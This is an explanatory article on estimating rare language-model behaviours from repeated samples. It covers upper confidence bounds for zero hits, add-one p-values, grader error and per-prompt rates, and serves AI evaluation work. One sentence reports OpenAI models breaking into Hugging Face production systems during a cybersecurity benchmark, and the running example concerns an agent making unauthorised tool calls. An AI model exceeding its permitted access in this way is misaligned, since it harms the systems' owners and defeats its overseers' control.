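# Estimating and testing rare model behaviours from repeated samples without reporting zero

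## What zero hits in a thousand samples leaves open

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can give a different answer each time a user sends it the same words. Some of those answers are rare. A model may, for example, break its instructions only once in ten thousand attempts. To estimate how often this happens, a tester must send the same input many times, count the outputs that show the behaviour, and infer how common it is among outputs nobody has seen. Other fields have long faced the same problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) mentions aircraft accidents and factory faults.

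The variation arises because the software chooses words at random. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over the next word. More exactly, the distribution covers tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with a new distribution until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it, so an answer made of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 has probability 0.05. Every possible answer to a given prompt (the text that the user sends) therefore has a definite probability, even though nobody could list them all.

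A *hit* is a sampled output that shows the behaviour a tester is looking for, according to a stated rule or grader. The *rate* is the probability that one output, sampled with a given prompt and sampling settings, is a hit. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that would count as hits. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution over next tokens before each draw. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their total probability to reach p. With both set to 1, the software samples from the model's unaltered distribution. Changing the prompt or the settings can change the rate, so "how often does this model misbehave?" can be answered only for a specified prompt and settings.

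Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measured such rates directly. With both settings at 1, they sampled 50 million responses of at most 50 tokens from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of 20 real user prompts. They then searched the responses for seven behaviours that a text-matching rule can detect, such as a profane word or a Chinese character. Of the 140 pairs of prompt and behaviour, 108 gave at least 500 hits, with rates from about one in ten down to one in 100,000. The other 32 gave fewer than 500. They chose a small model because they needed cheap samples. Few testers could afford to run a large model 50 million times on a long task.

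At those settings the true rate of a behaviour is almost never exactly zero. The last step of a language model normally converts its internal scores into probabilities with a formula that gives every token a probability above zero, so any text the tokens can spell is possible, though perhaps too unlikely to matter. (Setting top-p below 1 removes some tokens entirely and can make the true rate zero.) A tester who reports "zero" after a thousand samples has given the count in the sample and still has to estimate the model's rate.

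### Why one in a million matters

In the week to 26 June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent an average of 2.627 billion messages a day, according to Chatterji and colleagues. At that volume, a behaviour that appeared in one response in a million would occur about 2,600 times a day.

The count is out of date and almost certainly too low. The service had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025 and 1.2 billion by late September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If messages had grown only in proportion to users, the daily total would be around 4.5 billion, and the one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 4,500 times a day. Use per person has probably grown too, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the service more often over time.

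If a behaviour occurs in each sample with probability p, it is absent from any one sample with probability 1 − p, and from all of a thousand independent samples with probability (1 − p)^1000.

| True rate | Chance of no hit in 1,000 samples | Occurrences a day in 2,627 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 263,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 26,000 |
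| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 2,600 |

A behaviour that would occur more than two million times a day has a better than one in three chance of going undetected in the test. At the lowest rates in the table, the test is close to useless because the tester will nearly always see zero whether or not the behaviour exists. Dorman and colleagues say of direct sampling in general that, for a rare enough event, the estimate "will almost certainly give zero".

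The last column treats the rate as an average over everything users send, which a test on one prompt does not measure. A rate of one in a million across all traffic could mean that every prompt carries the same one-in-a-million risk, or that one prompt in a thousand carries a risk of one in a thousand and the rest carry none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by studying the probability of the behaviour separately for each query. They also address the problem of a model that gives safe responses in a small beta test but reveals dangerous information somewhere in billions of requests.

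For some behaviours, even one occurrence is too many. Xun and colleagues cite the case in which OpenAI models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers cannot measure the very low rates that matter for such behaviours just by drawing more samples, so some sample from an altered distribution in which hits are common, then weight the results to estimate the original rate.

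### A thousand samples and one later output

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a language model that can act by issuing tool calls. These are short structured requests, such as to send an email or delete a file, that other software carries out. The agent's instructions list the calls it may make. Before release, testers choose one prompt, a routine request to tidy a shared folder, and sample n = 1,000 outputs at fixed settings, each in a fresh run. A hit is an output that contains an unauthorised tool call, meaning one not on the list. The testers find k = 0 hits.

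Some weeks after release, an engineer wants to know whether the system in service is still the one the testers examined, since an update or a changed setting might have altered it unnoticed. The live service's log holds exactly one output to that same prompt, so nobody has picked it for looking odd. The engineer runs it through a grader, a program that scores how close an output came to an unauthorised call. The score means little without a comparison, so the engineer samples m = 999 new outputs to the prompt from the tested model and scores them with the same grader. None scores as high as the output from the log.

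The 999 new outputs are the *baseline draws*, and the one from the log is the *observed output*. We use 999 baseline draws so that the total is 1,000. The observed output need not be a hit, because the comparison uses only scores and every output has one.

### One zero for an estimate, another for a test

The company now has two zeros, 0 out of 1,000 and 0 out of 999, and they belong to different questions.

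The testers want to estimate how often the agent makes an unauthorised call on this prompt. This rate is a fixed but unknown number between 0 and 1, and their data are k hits in n samples. Their best single guess may be k/n = 0, but they can report much more than that by adding an *upper confidence bound*, a limit computed from the data by a procedure whose result falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of repetitions, usually 5%. With no hits, the bound at the 5% level is about 3/n, here 3 in 1,000.

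The engineer needs a test to judge whether the observed output could have come from the tested model. The *null hypothesis* is the claim being tested, which here is that the observed output came from the same source as the baseline draws. The *null distribution* is the distribution of the test score when that claim is true. Nobody can write down this distribution for this agent and grader, so the engineer uses the 999 baseline scores to approximate it. An *exceedance* is a baseline draw that scores at least as high as the observed output, and b is the number of exceedances, which here is 0. The *tail probability* is the unknown chance that one further baseline draw would be an exceedance. The engineer could learn it exactly only by drawing infinitely many samples.

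A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For the engineer, it is the probability that an output from an unchanged system would rank above all 999 baseline draws. It is neither the rate of unauthorised calls nor the probability that the system is unchanged, which also depends on how often updates go wrong at this company.

The two are easy to confuse because both involve sampling about a thousand outputs and counting the rare ones. The tail probability is also a rate. If a hit is defined as an output that scores at least as high as the observed one, b/m is the same as k/n. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found the confusion throughout genomics, where researchers generate the baseline by shuffling the labels on their samples. Published p-values from such tests were often too small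 by about 1/m, and many software packages could return exactly zero. They blame the "intuitive but mistaken idea" that the shuffling is meant to estimate the tail probability.

The mistake is to treat the engineer's threshold as fixed, like the testers' definition of a hit. The testers chose their definition before sampling, so another thousand outputs would estimate the same rate. The engineer's threshold is the score of the observed output, which under the null hypothesis is a random draw like the rest. Its tail probability therefore varies, from near a half for a typical output to near zero for an extreme one. Phipson and Smyth point out that over many repetitions, with scores on a continuous scale, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Some of the engineer's zeros will therefore come from less extreme outputs. If an output has a tail probability of 1 in 500, there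 is about a 14% chance that none of the 999 baseline draws will score as high.

A good answer to one question also doesn't help much with the other. Suppose the live system is unchanged but makes an unauthorised call once in 2,000 outputs. The agent has a problem, but the testers would see no hits in about six out of ten runs of their thousand-sample test, and the engineer's test would have no change to detect. Or suppose an update raised every score slightly without causing any extra unauthorised calls. The engineer could be right that something changed even though the rate the testers are estimating stayed the same.

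### Why 0/999 cannot be a p-value

People use p-values to limit false alarms. An engineer who raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less expects at most one false alarm per hundred checks of an unchanged system. This holds if the p-value is *valid*, meaning that when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is at or below a is at most a, for every level a.

We can use ranks to check whether b/m passes. Items are *exchangeable* when reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If the live system is unchanged, the observed output and the 999 baseline draws are 1,000 independent outputs from one source, so they are exchangeable, and the observed output is equally likely to take any rank (leaving ties aside). It therefore comes first in one check out of 1,000 on average, and b/m is 0/999 whenever it does.

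A p-value of zero would trigger an alarm at any threshold. An engineer who wanted no more than one false alarm in 10,000 checks, and so acted only on p-values of 0.0001 or less, would get one in 1,000, ten times the limit. A valid p-value must have no chance of being exactly zero under the null hypothesis, but this one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The add-one rule, (b+1)/(m+1), counts the observed output among the draws and gives 1/1,000, which is the actual probability.

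The problem gets worse with fewer samples. With only nine baseline draws, an unchanged system would produce 0/9 in one check out of ten, so engineers who sampled the least would most often claim the strongest possible evidence. Phipson and Smyth make a similar objection about permutation tests. Trying every possible shuffle can never give a p-value of zero, because the original arrangement is one of them, so trying only some of the shuffles shouldn't give zero either.

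With a single test, the error is tiny in absolute terms, 0 instead of 0.001, and an engineer using a threshold of 0.05 would make the same decision either way. The error matters when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study of 30,000 genes, none with any real effect, with 1,000 shuffles for each. About 30 of the genes will have b/m = 0 by chance. The usual correction for multiple tests is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests, or something similar, but 30,000 times zero is still zero, so all 30 would be reported as discoveries.

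## Stating a rate when there are few hits or none

If the company's testers find no unauthorised calls in 1,000 outputs, they can report how high the agent's rate of such calls could be before a sample with no hits would be surprising. This is more useful than reporting only the zero count.

The chance of no hits in n independent outputs, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as the rate p grows. It equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 1,000, that rate is 0.299%, or about one output in 334. At any higher rate, fewer than 5% of samples of 1,000 outputs would contain no hits. Testers who report 0.299% as the upper limit whenever such a sample has no hits will therefore set the limit too low in at most 5% of repetitions, whatever the true rate is.

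Taking logarithms gives a formula that is easier to remember. The equation becomes n log(1 − p) = log 0.05. Since log 0.05 is about −3 and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who read of complication rates of zero, or who had not yet had a serious complication themselves, provided they had more than 30 patients. With 30 patients the rule gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%. With 1,000 samples the figures are 0.300% and 0.299%. The rule's figure is always higher than the exact one.

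The 5% is a convention. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates how many records match a description, uses 10% instead, so its upper limit after a sample with no matches is 2.303/n. The service never shows an upper limit below 1%, however large the sample. It flags the result so that an interface can display "fewer than" a number, because an interval from zero to zero "would claim a certainty the sample cannot support".

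### Limits and estimates from the same zero

The Wald interval, the formula in most introductory textbooks, runs from zero to zero when there are no hits. It is the observed proportion k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n. With no hits, the standard error is zero. One hit in 1,000 gives an upper limit of 0.296%, slightly lower than the exact bound for no hits in the same number of samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the Wald interval's reliability "chaotic" and say that the usual textbook advice about when it is safe cannot be trusted.

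The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the zero-hit calculation to any number of hits, k. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer hits would have a chosen small probability. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so with no hits in 1,000 samples the upper end solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025, which gives 0.368%. The lower end is zero. Testers who care only about how high the rate might be can put the whole 5% at the upper end and report an upper limit of 0.299%, as long as they decide this before seeing the data.

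Wilson's interval uses 1.96 standard errors, as the Wald interval does, but computes them at each candidate rate instead of at k/n. With no hits, the upper end is the rate that lies 1.96 of its own standard errors above zero, which is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 0.383% here. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that this formula is similar to 3/n and that Wilson's version still works when n is below 3.

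Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate before any sampling, and use the data to update it to a *posterior*. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k hits in n samples, the average of its posterior is (k+1)/(n+2), an estimate that goes back to Laplace. With no hits in 1,000 this is 1/1,002. The same posterior puts 95% of its probability below 0.299%, practically the exact bound, and *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* uses this agreement to justify saying that the rate is "probably" below 3/n. (Without a prior, the 95% describes how often the procedure works, and nobody may attach a probability to the rate itself.)

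The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After no hits, 95% of its posterior probability lies below 0.19%.

| Figure for n = 1,000 | What it is | 0 hits | 1 hit | 3 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k/n | Estimate | 0 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Laplace, (k+1)/(n+2) | Estimate, uniform prior | 0.0998% (1/1,002) | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| Add-one figure, (k+1)/(n+1) | Not a limit on the rate | 0.0999% (1/1,001) | 0.20% | 0.40% |
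| Jeffreys, one-sided 95% | Bayesian limit, Jeffreys prior | 0.19% | 0.39% | 0.70% |
| Exact, one-sided 95% | Upper confidence bound | 0.299% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided 95% | Upper end of an interval | 0.368% | 0.56% | 0.87% |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | Upper end of an interval | 0.383% | 0.56% | 0.88% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to express near-ignorance, but one gives a limit more than 50% higher than the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from such conflicts that the prior should include real knowledge and be "candid" rather than conservative. This argument has some merit, because a uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the agent makes an unauthorised call in more than half its outputs, which no tester believes of a system ready for release. But a prior built from earlier versions of the agent persuades only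 readers who think the new version resembles them.

The exact bound needs no prior and, unlike the Jeffreys limit, has at least its stated coverage at every true rate. If the true rate were 0.2%, about 13% of samples would contain no hits, and the Jeffreys limit for each of them would be 0.19%, which is too low. The exact one-sided bound is therefore the better default for a safety claim addressed to outside readers.

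After a hit, the testers can also put a lower bound on the rate. One hit in 1,000 samples gives a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.0025% to 0.56%, whose ends differ by a factor of about 220. With three hits, that factor falls to 14. *First time seeing a rare event* uses the Jeffreys prior and gives a narrower interval for one hit in n samples, roughly 0.1/n to 4.7/n, which still spans a factor of more than 40.

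### Why the add-one figure is not a limit

With no hits in 1,000 samples, (k+1)/(n+1) gives 1/1,001. This is too low to be a cautious upper bound on the true rate, though it is easy to mistake for one because it isn't zero. If the true rate were exactly 1/1,001, about 37% of sets of 1,000 samples would contain no hits. At twice that rate, more than one set in eight would still contain none, so a set with no hits can't rule out a rate of 1/1,001 or somewhat higher.

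The 95% upper bound is three times the add-one figure of 1/1,001. If the true rate were just above 1/1,001, testers who reported the add-one figure as an upper limit would be wrong in 37% of repetitions, so its confidence level is at most about 63%. It is acceptable as a rough estimate because it hardly differs from Laplace's. When the engineer uses the same fraction as a p-value, it describes a rank and is not a limit on any rate.

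### How many samples a rate needs

A tester can also use the zero-hit equation to choose a sample size. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit when the rate is p, they need about 3/p samples.

One hit shows that the behaviour exists but gives only a rough estimate of its rate. If the true rate is p and k of n samples are hits, the standard error of k/n is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error r, which for small p is about 1/√(np), so n is about 1/(p r²). Since np is the expected number of hits, relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of hits. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 hits, and 5% requires about 400.

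| True rate | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit | Samples for r = 10% | Samples for r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | 4 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 100 million | 400 million |

The 500 hits that Xun and colleagues took as their threshold correspond to a relative standard error of about 4.5%. A common rule of thumb, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) examines, is to want 30 hits, which gives about 18%. That paper and *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) both insist on relative error, and the reason is simple: a margin of plus or minus 0.1 percentage points sounds tight, but if the rate is one in 10,000 the margin is ten times the rate. (All these formulas assume that the tester fixes n in advance; sampling until the first hit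 needs its own calculation.)

A company that wants to show that a rate is *below* some target can also fail to do so when the rate really is below it. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) studies a rule that accepts a rate as practically zero after log(0.05)/log(1 − ε) trials without a hit, where ε is the highest tolerable rate. For ε = 1%, this means 299 clean trials in a row. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time.

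To show that a rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs at least about 3,000 samples with no hits, and such a run is likely only if the true rate is far below the target. If the true rate is a tenth of the target, the chance of seeing no hits is about 74%. A tester who expects a few hits should plan a sample large enough to allow for them. For a target of 1%, about 775 samples can include up to three hits and still keep the exact upper bound at or below the target. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test about 46% of the time, compared with 22% for a test that requires no hits in about 300 samples.

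### Many behaviours checked at once

Suppose testers search the same 1,000 outputs for 200 kinds of misbehaviour. Each kind they don't find has its own 95% upper bound of 0.3%. But the testers can't be 95% confident that all the bounds hold at once, because there are 200 chances for one to be wrong.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, look for a single limit that covers every unseen category. The simplest way is to divide the permitted error a equally among the M behaviours. The limit p then solves (1 − p)^n = a/M, which gives about log(M/a)/n. With M = 200, a = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this is log(4,000)/1,000, or 0.83%. The limit grows with the logarithm of M, so checking 2,000 behaviours would raise it only to 1.06%.

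Colombi and colleagues warn that the upper limit fails if the error is shared among only the behaviours that stayed unseen, because the data then determine which behaviours are counted. For example, if 200 behaviours occur independently, each at a rate of 0.53%, on average about one of them will be missing from 1,000 outputs. A tester who finds one missing and applies the rule of three to it will report an upper limit of 0.3%, which is below the true rate. At least one behaviour will be missing, and the limit too low, in about six samples out of ten.

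Colombi and colleagues offer two improvements. The first refines the worst-case calculation, but for 200 behaviours and 1,000 samples it changes the limit by less than a thousandth of its value. The second replaces M with an effective number of behaviours computed from the sample. Each behaviour counts as (1 − k/n)^b, where k is its number of hits and b can be log n, about 7 here. An unseen behaviour counts as 1, and one that appears in half the outputs counts as less than 0.01. The effective number is the sum of these values plus a correction for sampling error, which is about 9 here. If 150 of the 200 behaviours each appeared in half the outputs, the limit would fall from 0.83% to about 0.71%.

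This gains nothing for a list of rare misbehaviours. A behaviour seen in one output in a hundred still counts as 0.93, so the effective number stays close to 200, and the correction can make the limit slightly higher than the simple one. The better bound also requires the behaviours to occur independently, but an output that contains an insult is more likely to contain profanity too. The simple bound doesn't require independence.

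If none of the 200 behaviours appears, the testers can get a much tighter bound by counting *any* of them as a hit. The whole group then has 0 hits in 1,000, so its combined rate is below 0.3%. Each behaviour's rate is also below 0.3%, because no behaviour can be more common than the group that contains it.

All of this requires a list written beforehand. Colombi and colleagues prove that when the list is open-ended, no limit computed from n and the confidence level alone can be valid. A valid limit must also use the data, and theirs uses an estimate of the average number of categories per sample.

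### When the grader makes mistakes

So far a hit has been whatever the grader flags. For many behaviours the grader is itself a language model, and it makes mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real hits that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other outputs that it passes. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. If the true rate is θ, then, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write it in slightly different form,

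observed rate = sensitivity × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ).

If a behaviour has a true rate of 1 in 100,000, and a grader catches every case but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other outputs, the observed rate will be about 0.101%, roughly a hundred times the true rate. In a million outputs, the grader would flag about 10 real cases and 1,000 false ones.

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the formula for θ:

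θ = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This works well when hits are common. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a grader that flags real hits only slightly more often than other outputs. When hits are rare, the estimate is unreliable even with an excellent grader, because the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. In the example, the number of false alarms varies by about 32 between samples of one million outputs, which is too much variation for the 10 real hits to stand out.

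The tester also has to know the false-positive rate. Estimating a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of 1 in 100,000 would take about ten million outputs that people had confirmed were not hits. Real calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and estimated its specificity from 94 pairs. The classifier got 91 of them right, which implies a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Any observed rate below 3.2% gives a negative corrected rate, which the procedure sets to zero. That may be reasonable for similar comments, but the procedure would report a rate of zero for almost every behaviour discussed here.

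A grader with no known false positives may still have a nonzero false-positive rate, just as an agent with no hits may still have a nonzero hit rate. *The First Positive* gives the example of a diagnostic test that produced 0 false positives in 13,000 cases, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Every positive result would be genuine if the false-positive rate were exactly zero, but only 4.9% would be if it were 1 in 13,000. To avoid treating such a rate as zero, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each calibration count when computing their confidence interval, as Laplace's estimate does.

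For rare behaviours, it is usually easier to have people read every flagged output. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, they would have about one output to read per thousand samples. If the readers are right, this removes the false positives, but the hits that the grader missed stay uncounted. If the grader catches a share s of real hits, the upper limit on the true rate is the upper limit on the confirmed rate divided by s. For example, if the grader catches half of the real hits, a limit of 0.3% becomes 0.6%.

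But s can be close to zero without anyone noticing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, and the usual calculation gives an upper limit of 3.7% for the rate of flags. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate didn't use the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only when the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded check.

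Zhang and colleagues point out that no adjustment can correct a zero from a grader that cannot detect the defect, because the grader returns zero whether the defect is rare or constant. Before trusting a sample with no hits, a tester can plant known hits among the outputs and count how many the grader finds.

### Rates that differ between prompts

The company's test used one prompt. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) handle a set of prompts by giving each its own rate and prior, sampling several outputs per prompt, and updating each rate separately. They then combine the posteriors into a distribution for any summary of interest. An exact formula gives this distribution for the number of prompts whose rates are above a threshold. For the average rate and the rate on the worst prompt, they approximate it by drawing random values from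 the posteriors.

In one test, gpt-4o-mini was given 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection and its refusals were counted. There was an estimated 90% probability that it refused at least one of the requests less than 2% of the time. An average refusal rate would have hidden this, and a single run couldn't have distinguished a request that the model nearly always answers from one that it happened to answer that time.

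Their method can also choose which prompt to sample next to reduce the uncertainty fastest, which saved many samples on some benchmarks. It gave no significant advantage on JailbreakBench, where they asked how many requests the model refused more than 95% of the time, because most of the prompts behaved alike. Testers looking for rare failures will often find that most of their prompts behave alike too.

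Using a separate prior for each prompt causes trouble when nearly every count is zero. Suppose 100 prompts each get 50 outputs, all clean. With the Jeffreys prior, each prompt's estimated rate is 0.5/51, so the estimated average is about 1%. But 5,000 clean outputs put the average rate over these prompts below 0.06%. The estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, and because the prior is applied 100 times, the posterior for the average is narrow and looks well supported. Longjohn and colleagues suggest, as future work, a model that shares information across prompts, which should help.

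To bound the average rate over a fixed set of prompts with equal numbers of outputs, applying the rule of three to the pooled count is simpler and safer than using the Bayesian summaries. That bound does not automatically apply to prompts outside the set, because outputs clustered on a few prompts carry less information about other prompts than the same number spread over many. The Bayesian summaries are most useful for finding the worst prompt, provided each prompt has enough samples for the data to outweigh the prior.

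### Writing down a zero

A reader of the company's test needs the count and the sample size, so that anyone who prefers another limit can compute it. The prompt and settings belong in the sentence too, along with the type of bound and any assumption about missed hits. If the testers sampled with temperature and top-p both at 1, they could write:

> "We found 0 unauthorised tool calls in 1,000 independent outputs to the folder-tidying prompt, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 1. Assuming our checker misses no such calls, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 0.30%."

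## Testing one output against baseline draws

The engineer, whose 999 baseline draws included no exceedances, still needs a p-value. The add-one rule gives a valid one if the engineer follows these steps in order:

1. Fix the score, and decide whether high or low values count as extreme, before looking at the observed output.
2. Draw m baseline outputs from the source that the null hypothesis names, with the same prompt and settings.
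3. Count the exceedances, b, including baseline draws that tie with the observed output.
4. Report (b+1)/(m+1), along with b and m.

In the running example, high scores are the extreme ones, m is 999 and b is 0, so the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If three baseline draws had scored as high as the observed output, the p-value would have been 4/1,000. The counts belong in the report because different experiments can produce the same p-value. Nine exceedances among 9,999 draws also give 0.001, but they estimate the tail probability much more precisely.

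### Fixing the score and counting ties

Choosing the score before reading the logged output matters because almost any long output is odd in some way. Suppose the engineer reads the output first, notices that it ends with a joke, and decides to score every output for humour. The logged output will probably rank near the top even if the system hasn't changed.

Testing without choosing in advance whether to look for high or low scores also raises the false-alarm rate, though by less. If an engineer computes a p-value for each direction and keeps the smaller, an output in either the top 50 or the bottom 50 of the 1,000 will raise an alarm at the 5% level, which doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%. Doubling the smaller p-value corrects for this.

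Researchers in other fields use both one-sided and two-sided tests. *Experience-dependent emergence of multi-scale spatial organization during foraging in freely moving marmosets* compares monkeys' choices with simulated ones and tests only in the direction predicted beforehand. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a study of computer-predicted protein structures, scores each result by its distance from the expected value, so a large deviation in either direction counts as extreme.

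Ties are common when a grader gives whole-number marks. Suppose the observed output gets 7 out of 10, two baseline draws score higher, and four others also get 7. Then b is 6 and the p-value is 0.007. Leaving out the ties would give 0.003.

With a coarser grader, leaving out ties can make the test invalid. Suppose the grader scores 99% of the tested model's outputs zero because they show no sign of an unauthorised call. A typical observed output also scores zero, so all 999 baseline draws score at least as high and the p-value is correctly 1. If the engineer counted only strictly higher scores, b would be about 10 and the p-value about 0.011. Nearly every output from an unchanged system would then look like fairly strong evidence of a change.

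### Validity from ranks

Suppose the live system is unchanged and no two scores are equal. The observed output and the m baseline draws are then exchangeable, so every ordering of them by score is equally likely. With m = 3, the four outputs can be ordered in 24 ways. The observed output takes each place in six of them, so it has a 1/4 chance of taking any given place. For any m, the chance is 1/(m+1).

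Counting from the top, the observed output is in place b + 1, because b baseline draws scored higher. The add-one p-value is this place divided by the number of places. It is at or below a level a when the place is no greater than a(m+1). If floor(x) means x rounded down to a whole number, there are floor(a(m+1)) such places, and so

probability of a false alarm = floor(a(m+1)) / (m+1).

This can't be more than a, so the p-value is valid. It equals a exactly when a(m+1) is a whole number. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* recommends choosing the number of simulations with this in mind, and lists 19, 99, 999 and 9,999 as suitable for a 5% test. With the engineer's 999 draws, exactly 50 of the 1,000 places give a p-value of 0.05 or less.

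The test stays valid when outputs have equal scores. Breaking ties at random keeps the observed output equally likely to take any place in the list. Counting every tie as an exceedance instead can only move it further down, which raises the p-value. This makes the test conservative, meaning that it gives fewer false alarms than the level allows.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2018) removes this conservatism by placing the observed output at random among the outputs it ties with. In the marks-out-of-ten example, the p-value would fall between 0.002 and 0.007, with every value equally likely. This uses the full permitted error rate, but two engineers with the same scores could reach different decisions. The larger p-value is the better choice for a check that colleagues may need to reproduce.

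A 5% test on 1,000 outputs in effect compares the observed score with a cut-off near the 50th highest score. Hemerik and Goeman also point out that the test's false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, even though this cut-off only estimates the score that 5% of the model's outputs exceed and may be too high or too low in any one set of draws. The rate holds over repeated checks, each with new baseline draws, because the distribution of the rank is known even though the score's is not.

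### Validity from Phipson and Smyth's integral

Phipson and Smyth derive the same result differently. Let q be the tail probability of the observed output, so that each of the m independent draws is an exceedance with probability q. If the engineer knew q, they could calculate the chance of exactly b exceedances as C(m,b) q^b (1 − q)^(m−b), where C(m,b) is the number of ways to choose b draws out of m.

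The engineer doesn't know q. But if the system is unchanged and scores are continuous, q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, because the model produces an output from its own top 1% exactly 1% of the time, and likewise for any other percentage. Averaging over all values of q gives

P(b exceedances) = ∫₀¹ C(m,b) q^b (1 − q)^(m−b) dq = 1/(m+1).

When b = 0, the expression inside the integral is (1 − q)^m, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/(m+1), or 1/1,000 for the engineer's 999 draws. For other values of b, the integral of q^b (1 − q)^(m−b) is b!(m−b)!/(m+1)!, and C(m,b) is m!/(b!(m−b)!). Their product is m!/(m+1)!, which is again 1/(m+1).

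If nothing has changed, the number b of the m baseline draws that match or beat the observed output is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. The values from 0 to b make up b + 1 of these m + 1 possibilities, so the chance of seeing b or fewer such draws is (b+1)/(m+1). The add-one figure is therefore a p-value in the strict sense, with b as the test statistic.

Laplace's estimate of the testers' hit rate uses the same integral, but it assumes a uniform prior, which a sceptical reader could reject. In the engineer's test, the uniform distribution follows from the null hypothesis, so the engineer needs no prior.

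The rank argument covers more cases, since it needs only exchangeability, while the integral also uses independent draws and continuous scores.

### How often b/m gives a false alarm

Because b is uniform on the numbers from 0 to m, the error rate of the uncorrected fraction is easy to calculate. The engineer who uses b/m raises an alarm when b is no greater than ma. There are floor(ma) + 1 such values, including zero, so

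probability of a false alarm with b/m = (floor(ma) + 1) / (m+1).

| Baseline draws, m | Intended rate 5% | Intended rate 1% | Intended rate 0.1% | Intended rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 999 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

With 20 baseline draws, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of nearly 10%. With 100 draws and an intended rate of 0.1%, the actual rate is about ten times that. With m draws, even the strictest threshold can't bring the rate below 1/(m+1), the chance that the observed output ranks first among all m+1 outputs.

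In the row for 999 draws, b/m leads to the same decisions as the add-one rule at the 5%, 1% and 0.1% thresholds. With 1,000 draws, its false-alarm rate at the 0.1% threshold doubles, because a single exceedance gives exactly 1/1,000 and also triggers an alarm. Phipson and Smyth show that the rate is always too high when the threshold a is a multiple of 1/m (below 1) or is less than 1/(m+1). The rate can be too low at other thresholds, especially those near 1, which few people use.

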